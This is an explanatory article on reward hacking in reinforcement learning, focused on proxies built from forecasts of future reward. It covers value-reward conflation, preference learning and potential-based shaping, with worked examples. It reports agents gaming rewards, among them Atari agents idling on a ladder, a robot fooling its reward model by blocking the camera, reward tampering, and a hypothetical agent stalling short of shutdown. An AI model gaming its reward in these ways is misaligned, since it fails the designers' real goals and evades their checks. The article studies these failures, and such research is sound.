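# Reward Hacking When Rewards Depend on Expected Future Reward

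## Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In the simplest case, the reward comes only after the outcome. A chess program, for example, gets a point for winning and nothing before that. Learning from such rare rewards is slow, so designers often give rewards earlier. They may reward a position that looks promising, a rise in the estimated chance of success, an observation the program failed to predict, or a plan that a human judge expects to work. All these rewards depend on a forecast, and a program can sometimes collect them without ever achieving the intended outcome. Whether it can depends on exactly how the forecast enters the reward, which requires some notation to state.

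### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its present situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward, written r, and a new state. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. The return G is the sum of the rewards along one run, with later rewards scaled down:

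G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps later counts for 0.81 of its full amount.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The action with the highest immediate reward may not have the highest value. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a low-battery drone serving network users. Hovering over a dense cluster of users brings a high reward now, while flying off to recharge brings less now but may bring more in total.

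Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a short chain of squares, and a version of it makes the arithmetic plain. Three squares, s₁, s₂ and s₃, lead to a goal. The agent moves one square forward or back at each step. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the run, and every other move pays 0. For an agent that always moves forward, with γ = 0.9:

- V(s₃) = 1
- V(s₂) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
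- V(s₁) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Each line uses the one before it. The general rule, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state, is the Bellman equation. At γ = 0, only s₃ has any value, so an agent in s₁ has no reason to prefer moving forward to moving back. At γ = 1, all three squares are worth 1 and a detour doesn't reduce the return, so the agent again lacks guidance, as Murphy points out.

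An agent rarely knows these values in advance. It can estimate them by finishing many runs and averaging the returns, which is the Monte Carlo method, or it can adjust its estimate after every step. Temporal-difference learning takes the second course. After each move the agent computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds a fraction of δ, the learning rate, to its estimate of V(s). The quantity δ is the temporal-difference error. It has a sign: positive when the step went better than the estimate implied, negative when it went worse. Since V(s′) is itself an estimate, it stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet seen. Researchers call this substitution bootstrapping, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) credits it with allowing an agent to learn from incomplete sequences of experience.

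Suppose all the estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to the goal. On the first run, only the last step produces an error, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(s₃) rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step from s₂ to s₃ produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(s₂) rises to 0.225. The estimate for s₁ first changes on the third run.

| | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
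| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Once the estimates are correct, every error along the chain is zero. Murphy notes that the method converges to the right values under suitable conditions when each state has its own table entry. It may diverge if a neural network replaces the table.

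### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the one on which the agent in fact trains, and the two usually differ because few goals reduce to a formula. Many proxies are reward models: functions, usually neural networks, that engineers fit to human judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, set out the standard recipe. People look at two runs and say which they prefer, and the engineers assume that the probability of preferring run 1 is

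1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns that the model assigns to the two runs. Equal returns imply an even split, and a lead of 2 implies a preference about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails to raise the true reward, or lowers it. A well-known case is a boat-racing game in which the agent circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a property of two reward functions. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A true reward and a proxy reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

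J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Moving from π′ to π increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it reverses one pair of plans. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

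Very few imperfect proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy does so. An agent can shift those counts by slightly changing its action probabilities, and unless one of those conditions holds, some small shift raises the expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

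For a finite list of policies, however, there is a proxy that no policy on the list can hack and that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The original theorem lacked this condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds.

Calling a proxy hackable, though, only means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and an agent may never find that change. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training on the proxy would seldom produce. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative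 to a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, an agent that improves on the base policy is not reward hacking, even if the proxy steered it away from a much better result.

### Value in the algorithm and value in the reward

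Nearly every reinforcement-learning system forecasts future reward, and this is not a problem in itself. In temporal-difference learning, the estimated value of the next state is part of the target for the current state's value. In actor-critic methods, a second learned function, the critic, estimates values so that the agent can judge whether an action did better than usual. In both cases the agent's objective is still the sum of rewards, and the value estimate helps the agent maximize it.

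Learning tends to correct errors in the value estimates. Suppose the estimate for s₂ in the chain is 2 instead of 0.9, while the estimate for s₃ is right. The next step from s₂ to s₃ gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate drops to 1.45. Each later visit halves the remaining excess. In the meantime the agent may make poor choices, but it gains nothing from the error because the objective doesn't reward high estimates.

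Suppose the designer now rewards the agent for arriving in a square with that square's value, 0.9 for s₂ and 1 for s₃, on top of the 1 for entering the goal. An agent that starts in s₁ and walks straight to the goal collects 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61 in discounted proxy reward. An agent that steps to s₂ and then moves back and forth between s₂ and s₃ forever collects about 9.47. Their true returns are 0.81 and 0. Because the proxy reverses the true ranking of these two policies, it is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, even though the forecasts are accurate for an agent heading for the goal. They are wrong for the agent that never enters it, and a forecaster that kept learning from that agent's true rewards would eventually lower both values to zero. If the forecasts stay fixed, or describe what a competent agent could earn, the agent can keep collecting proxy reward without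 reaching the goal.

### How an expectation can enter a reward

The expectation comes from a forecaster, which may be a value network, a reward model, a language model or a person. A designer can turn the forecast into reward in several ways, and the step from s₂ to s₃ shows how much the choice matters. In the last column, the forecaster rates s₃ at 2 instead of 1.

| What the agent gets paid for | Formula | Correct forecast | s₃ overrated |
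|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the forecast | V(s′) | 1 | 2 |
| Change in the forecast | γV(s′) − V(s) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Size of the prediction error | \|r + γV(s′) − V(s)\| | 0 | 0.9 |

Rewarding the level of the forecast gives the agent reward every time it visits a promising state. Rewarding the change in the forecast gives it reward for moving to a more promising state, and it loses reward if the forecast later falls. The formula for the change is a case of potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward with known guarantees. Rewarding the size of the prediction error treats good and bad surprises alike, which suits designers who want an agent to explore what it cannot yet predict. On this step, the change and the size of the error are equal because the true reward is zero and the forecast went up.

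The last way expected future reward can enter the reward is through a person's forecast. A rater may score a plan, an answer or a half-finished task before anyone knows how it turns out, so the score reflects what the rater expects. This can also happen unintentionally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and expect them to keep her healthy. A reward model that treats her choice as evidence of immediate enjoyment will credit the vegetables with the health benefits she expects. Marklund and colleagues call this error conflating reward and value.

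### Three ways to be paid without delivering

The shuttling agent lingers where a correct forecast of reward is high, and a salesperson can do the same. Suppose a firm pays a salesperson a bonus for every month in which a large client is ready to sign. The firm's forecast is accurate, since the client would sign if asked. But signing ends the bonus, so the salesperson keeps the negotiation open. A better forecaster would not help. The firm would have to stop paying repeatedly for the same prospect, or pay more for the signature than the salesperson would earn by waiting.

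Chance errors in a forecast can also inflate a reward that depends on it. Imagine a literary scout whose fee depends on the sales that a publisher's reader predicts for the manuscript he submits. He shows the reader ten manuscripts, each of which would sell 10,000 copies. The reader's guess for each is equally likely to be 8,000 or 12,000, so the guesses are right on average. The scout submits the manuscript with the highest guess, and the chance that at least one of the ten got 12,000 is 1,023 in 1,024. He doesn't need to deceive anyone or know that the guess is wrong, because choosing the highest forecast selects for error as well as merit. Having more options makes an error in his favour more likely. Greater accuracy does help here, and so would a fresh opinion on the chosen manuscript from a reader whose mistakes are independent.

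An agent can also act to make the forecast wrong. A homeowner who wants a bigger loan paints over the damp before the surveyor visits. The surveyor's method may be sound for the houses he normally sees, and it fails here only because the homeowner hid the damp. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that learned to fool its reward model by placing itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. They also treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the sensors or memory that produce its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. A second surveyor who sees the same fresh paint is likely to make the same mistake, so an independent opinion protects the lender much less than it would protect the publisher from the scout.

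During training, a forecasting error that an agent first benefits from by chance can gradually become one that the agent causes. An agent may stumble on a camera angle from which its failures look like successes, earn reward for it, and learn to seek that angle out. Its policy then reliably produces the conditions under which the forecaster fails, whether or not anything in the agent represents the forecaster as mistaken.

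## Rewarding a state for its expected future reward

Marklund and colleagues worked out how little of a correct forecast of future reward must be added to an agent's reward before it lingers instead of finishing its task. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, wanted only because they lead to something else. Reaching an instrumental goal may bring no reward, or even a negative one, and still have a high value. A proxy that rewards the agent for being at an instrumental goal conflates reward and value.

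Their definition applies to tasks that never end, in which policies compete on average reward per step. Total future reward can be infinite in such a task, so they use a relative value. If r* is the average reward of the best policy, then

V*(s) = E[(r₀ − r*) + (r₁ − r*) + (r₂ − r*) + … | start in s, follow the best policy]

or, strictly, the limit of the discounted version of this sum as γ approaches 1. If one state has a relative value 5 higher than another, an agent that starts there ends up 5 ahead in total reward, on average. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, in every state,

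c·r̂(s) + k = (1 − β)·r(s) + β·V*(s)

for some positive c and some constant k, where β is above 0 and no higher than 1. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts true reward and one part value. At β = 1, it is simply the value. The constants c and k allow for a change of scale or a fixed bonus in every state, neither of which alters the ranking of policies.

### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues built the smallest environment they could in which conflation does serious damage. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it moves to an intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. The reward in the intermediate state is −1 per step. When the agent tries to move on from there, it always reaches the goal, where the reward is M, and then always returns to the waiting state. The agent can stay in the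 waiting state or the intermediate state for as long as it likes.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average: 100 in the waiting state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The round's total reward is −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/102 ≈ 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy moves to the intermediate state and stays there, losing 1 at every step.

Now suppose the proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 1. A full round then earns 21/102 ≈ 0.206 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step.

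| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep making the round trip | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

We need to compare only these three policies, because any other policy's division of time is a mixture of theirs, so it can't earn more than the best of them.

A bonus much smaller than 1, about one hundredth of the goal's reward, is enough to turn the best policy into the worst. If the intermediate state gives a reward of x, the round trip earns (x + 20)/102 per step and staying earns x. Staying earns more when 102x > x + 20, which means x > 20/101 ≈ 0.198. The general threshold is εM/(1 + ε).

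The forecasts in this example are correct. With the waiting state set at 0, the intermediate state has a relative value of about 18.63 and the goal about 19.81. An agent that reaches the intermediate state is therefore about 18.63 ahead of one that is still waiting, provided that it moves on. A reward of 1 for getting there looks small by comparison, but the agent can collect that reward at every step by staying, even though the future reward that justified it comes only if the agent leaves.

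### How slight the conflation can be

Theorem 1 generalises the example. Suppose the degree of conflation is always at least some fixed amount, however small. Then if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy reward earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

With the numbers above, the proxy reward of degree β in the intermediate state is −(1 − β) + 18.63β, or about −1 + 19.63β, while the reward at the goal stays almost exactly 20. Staying in the intermediate state becomes the best policy once its reward exceeds 0.198, which happens at β ≈ 0.061. At β = 0.05 the intermediate reward is still slightly negative, and the agent keeps making the round trip. At β = 0.07 it stays in the intermediate state permanently. Performance doesn't decline gradually between the two policies, so a designer who tested the proxy at β = 0.05 would see nothing wrong.

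When M is large and ε is small, the critical degree is roughly 1/M + ε. The share of value needed to cancel the cost of 1 per step is 1/M, and ε is the further share needed to beat the round trip. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent can leave the waiting state to pursue it about once in 1,000 steps, the critical degree of conflation is about 0.2%. The published proof requires much stricter conditions, ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so for M = 20 it covers only degrees above 0.67.

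### How preference data turns value into reward

Designers sometimes write conflation into a reward by hand. In the boat race, the agent circled to collect items that were meant only to help it finish laps quickly. Marklund and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding subgoals for this reason in the 1998 edition of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

Conflation can also arise when nobody intends to reward a subgoal. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the usual method of learning a reward from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The method applies the preference formula given earlier and assumes that a person scores each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward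 Learning* (2025), give a case where this assumption is implausible. A robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid, and only the treasure carries a reward. One clip shows the robot moving towards the treasure and another shows it moving away. Neither clip contains any reward, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would choose the clip where the robot gets closer.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a formula that allows for this. It scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the value the person assigns to the final state:

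P(clip 1 preferred) = σ([Σr + V(final state)] in clip 1 − [Σr + V(final state)] in clip 2)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, as in the standard formula.

Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues covers what happens if people choose by this formula while engineers fit the standard one. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same state s, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₂. The person scores them r(s) + V*(s₁) and r(s) + V*(s₂). The reward r(s) cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between s₁ and s₂. The engineers' model scores the same clips r̂(s) + r̂(s₁) and r̂(s) + r̂(s₂), and it fits the choices best when

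r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂) = V*(s₁) − V*(s₂)

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

The three-state example shows how this distorts the goal's reward. Suppose a person compares a clip that moves from the intermediate state to the goal with one that stays in the intermediate state. The true rewards of the two final states differ by 21, but their values differ by only about 1.19, because someone in the intermediate state can still reach the goal a step later. A person who looks ahead therefore has only a 77% chance of preferring the clip that reaches the goal. The standard model, fitted to that percentage, gives the goal 1.19 more reward than the intermediate state. An agent trained on this learned reward earns about 18.63 per step by staying in the intermediate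 state and 0.38 by making the round trip.

By Theorem 3, this failure occurs for every ε between 0 and 1 as long as M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, and at ε = 0.01 the failure occurs once M exceeds about 1.01, so it occurs in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing. Longer clips contain more true reward, and the function learned from them is a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues state that severe misalignment also occurs with longer clips, but Theorems 2 and 3 cover only single steps.

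### Evidence from Atari games

The main experimental evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using rewards learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Normally the researchers kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. In a separate test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

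In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video of the run in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs. This closely parallels the three-state example, since the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but can't repeatedly complete the level.

Private Eye is more complicated. The agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues take the missed jumps as a sign that the reward model also rewarded almost catching him, which they treat as a separate cause. Being near the window is a means to catching the suspect, whereas a failed jump may be rewarded because it resembles a successful one.

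Human foresight probably did not put the reward on the ladder, though. Van Roy attributes the agent's behaviour to the anticipation in people's choices, but Ibarz and colleagues got most of their labels from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, and the frozen reward models appear to have come from those runs. Ibarz and colleagues attributed the behaviour to imprecise timing instead. A comparison tests only the total reward in a clip, so if a clip ends in success, the model can fit the label just as well by rewarding the agent a second early. A reward model may therefore learn to give reward early from labels that contain no forecast.

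The same doubt applies to a result that Marklund and Van Roy cite as a sign that people choose by anticipated reward, because the comparisons also came from a program. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on 1,400 of these comparisons slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that this was because their method rewards any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

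The runs in which contractors supplied the labels give better evidence about people. Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points. The agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

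Rewarding progress can also help. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the early reward gave this one something to learn from.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When they kept collecting labels, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. This should work well when the labels follow the game score, because an agent idling on a ladder scores no points. It may work less well with a person who judges clips by what she expects to happen next. If she still expects the agent to fetch the key, she will keep preferring the top of the ladder to the bottom, and her new labels will repeat the mistake until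 her forecast matches what this agent actually does.

### When people reward good decisions

People may judge an action by comparing it with the alternatives rather than by the value of the state it leads to. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and co-authors, who found that people teaching with rewards and punishments often signal how good an action was relative to the best one. An agent that treats these signals as ordinary reward can learn to stay in states with no true reward. For instance, if a teacher praises every step in the right direction and ignores every step back, the learner can keep getting praise by walking back and forth.

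Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out when this confusion is harmless. The optimal advantage of an action is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. In one of their illustrations, two clips of two steps each cost 2, but one follows the best route and the other leaves the agent 4 worse off than it could have been. Partial return predicts an even split between the clips, while regret predicts that people will choose the better route about 98% of the time.

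If people choose by regret and engineers assume partial return, the function the engineers learn approximates the advantage. An agent rewarded with the exact advantage still does best by always taking the best action, because that earns 0 in every state and no action earns more. In the three-state example, moving always has an advantage of 0, staying in the waiting state has −0.19 and staying in the intermediate state has −1.19. The agent that lingered when rewarded with the value of each state now gets a negative reward for staying, because the advantage subtracts the value of the agent's current state. Potential-based shaping can produce the same reward.

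However, learned advantages contain errors that an agent can exploit if it adds them up. Suppose two moves take the agent from one state to another and back, and the learned function gives each of them 0.1 when neither should exceed 0. The agent gains 0.2 per loop and has no reason to finish the task. Knox and colleagues show that treating the learned advantage as a reward changes the result only if the highest advantage in some state differs from 0, and that the damage depends on how much reward the best loop gives. They recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage in the current state instead of using advantages as rewards, so that the agent has no sum to exploit.

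They apply the same reasoning to chat models. Engineers often learn a reward from comparisons made within a conversation and then train the model to maximise it one reply at a time, as if γ were 0. If the learned function is really an advantage, this is sensible even in conversations with many turns, because the best action has the highest advantage at any discount factor.

When moves have predictable results, the regret of a clip is the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return. The two accounts of how people choose therefore give identical comparisons between clips that start in the same state, as all the clips in Theorem 2 do. The result depends on where the engineers' model can place the reward. If it rewards states, they recover the value, and the agent lingers. If it rewards actions, they recover the advantage plus an unknown constant in each state, and badly chosen constants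 can create loops with positive total reward.

### What the argument assumes

An agent that maximises average reward over an endless run does not discount later rewards. Discounting can make an agent leave the intermediate state, even in the version where the proxy gives a reward of 1 there. For an agent already in that state, with γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving on brings 1 now and 0.9 × 20 = 18 at the next step. Staying becomes the better choice only when γ exceeds about 0.96. But Ibarz and colleagues set γ at 0.99 for their Atari agents, and at that level staying is worth 100 and moving on about 70, even counting what the agent could earn after coming back.

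If the agent has 50 steps left before a deadline, it earns the most proxy reward by spending 49 of them in the intermediate state and the last one at the goal. Its proxy reward is 69, but its true reward is −29 because it loses more in the intermediate state than it gains at the goal. If it had moved on at once and then stayed in the waiting state, its true reward would have been 19.

Whether conflation does harm also depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to it: some states offer high reward but can't be visited often, and others offer high value but below-average reward, and the agent can visit them as often as it chooses. Without the delay in the waiting state (ε = 1), the agent could reach the goal every third step. Even under complete conflation, the proxy would then favor the round trip, which would earn about 6.67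 per step, over staying, which would earn about 6.33.

Tasks that finish once and for all have the first property in an extreme form. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion briefly and then builds up to longer periods. A reward function learned from expert transcripts might reward the brief periods. A cured patient would no longer do these exercises, so the therapist would earn the most reward by never moving past them. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a person whose goal is for an agent to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent has a reason to keep taking them without ever shutting down. They acknowledge that an attentive company would probably notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it, but they worry that the corrected system might then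 pursue another instrumental goal.

The definition of conflation also requires the proxy to be the same mixture of reward and value in every state, which Marklund and colleagues concede is probably too strict for learned rewards in practice. The example doesn't need this condition, because a misplaced 0.198 in one state is enough to produce its result. But Theorem 1 applies only to that example, and they leave a result for a broad class of environments to later work. They also assume that the person assigns each state its correct value under the best policy, which requires a lot of foresight from a rater who has watched a clip for two seconds.

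### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose that if people choose by bootstrapped return, engineers should fit that formula, with separate functions for reward and value, and train the agent on the reward alone. The value function can then account for the future reward a person expects, which would otherwise be included in the learned reward. In their grid example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that it can leave through the left wall and reappear on the right. She therefore prefers clips in which the robot goes left. Engineers who interpret her choices as advantages, and who know that the wall is solid, infer that she wants something on the left. With two functions, they can give the left edge a high value and no reward.

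This separation depends on two assumptions. First, the person's preferences over endless futures must fit some reward function. Second, the person must judge every clip by imagining how it continues, using the same policy and the same beliefs about the environment each time. In this imagined future, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the person's choices between clips. In any such pair, r ranks endless futures as the person would. This result holds even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong.

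The comparisons must be varied enough to tell the two functions apart. Reward accumulates along a clip, whereas value counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, that state's value cancels and the choice reveals a difference in reward. Comparisons between clips with different endings then reveal the values. The data in Theorem 2 would be useless here because the reward cancels from every comparison, so any reward function fits equally well. The proof of the general result assumes that engineers can learn the person's preference between every pair of clips. If choices follow the logistic formula exactly, short clips are sufficient. In either case, the clips must show enough for the person to judge whether her goals are being met, and her reward must depend on states the learning program can observe.

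Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top-right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from each person's choices. It took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, labeling for this small grid would take 20 hours. The researchers had made the problem harder by excluding pairs with the same final state. When they instead made all clips end in the same state, learning was faster, especially when values were large. Without this restriction, multiplying the values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Long tasks with a distant reward are likely to have large values, and they are also where anticipation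 matters most.

The simulated people in the test chose by exactly the formula the method assumes. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which methods would recover a suitable reward from unlimited data if people chose in other ways. For choices by advantage, they assume that the engineers know how the environment really works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
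|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Fitting the bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives in this table. In principle, it has no disadvantage if people choose by partial return, because the value function can be zero everywhere. It still fails if people judge actions by their advantage and misunderstand the environment, because every score already includes that error.

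The last row also shows that the standard method can fail even when raters are accurate. Suppose action a earns 0 and action b earns 0.5, but the clip of a ends in a state worth 1 and the clip of b in a state worth −1. The person prefers the clip of a about 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the standard method will rank a above b, so the reward it learns depends on which clips the engineers happened to show.

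Even the repaired method may leave too much error for an environment as sensitive as the three-state example. There the agent goes wrong if the learned reward in the intermediate state is 0.2 instead of −1. That error of 1.2 is about 6% of the reward range, which runs from −1 to 20. In the grid experiment, the typical error was still 10% after 15,000 comparisons.

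## Rewarding changes in expected value

A designer who wants to reward promising states can base the reward on changes in expected value instead of its level. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two designs for training an agent to track a target. The direct version rewards the agent with its current score at every step. The other rewards only improvements in the score, so an agent gets no further reward for staying at the highest score.

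The agent must also lose reward when its expected value falls. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward for the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and wasn't penalised for the rest, and because a steady turn kept the bicycle stable.

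If the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each metre of progress, riding to the goal earns 1,000. Each lap of a circle 60 metres across earns about 60, so the agent has earned more than that after 17 laps. If it also got a reward of −1 for each metre in the wrong direction, the rewards from each lap would add up to zero.

### Why the changes cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form for such bonuses that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following to the true reward for each move from s to s′:

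F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The potential might be a value estimate, a probability of success, or the negative distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues also showed how to construct potentials from distances and subgoals.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_N, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

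The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential except the last, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence it because it hasn't yet acted. So for every policy π,

J_proxy(π) = J_true(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

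All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the true reward and the proxy reward are unhackable. The proof doesn't assume that the potential is accurate, so the ranking stays the same even if the forecaster is badly wrong.

In the chain of squares, with γ = 0.9, an agent rewarded for the level of the forecast got more reward by shuttling than by walking to the goal. In the last two columns, the agent is rewarded for changes in the forecast instead, with the goal's potential set to 0.

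| Route from s₁ | True return | Level paid | Change paid | Change paid, s₃ rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle forever | 0 | 9.47 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

When the proxy rewards changes in expected value, the direct route leads by 0.81, the same as its lead in true reward. Doubling the forecast for s₃ raises the reward for the step into s₃ and lowers the reward for the step out of it, by amounts that cancel.

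Rewarding changes in expected value also gives the correct result in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues. Without discounting, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, so staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step and the round trip earns 0.186, whatever potentials the designer assigned.

With discounting, a single loop may not add up to zero. The agent loses 0.19 by moving from s₃ to s₂ and back. If the potentials were negative, such as negated distances, a loop would bring a small gain. Neither effect alters the ranking, because the total over the whole run is always −Φ(s₀), and a loop only changes when the agent receives it.

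*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a second proof, which counts visits to states instead of following a path. Each arrival in a state adds that state's potential, and each departure subtracts it. In an endless run, after allowing for discounting, a policy leaves each state as often as it arrives or starts there, so everything cancels except the potentials of the starting states.

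### What shaping can still do

A bonus that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still help an agent learn by giving it feedback earlier. Suppose the potential of each square in the chain equals its correct value. Every forward move then earns 0, including the last, where the reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. Moving back from s₃ earns −0.19, and moving back from s₂ earns −0.171. The agent can now choose correctly by looking only at its next reward, whereas the true reward gave it no information until the final step. Grześ notes that Ng and colleagues regarded the optimal value function as the best potential for learning.

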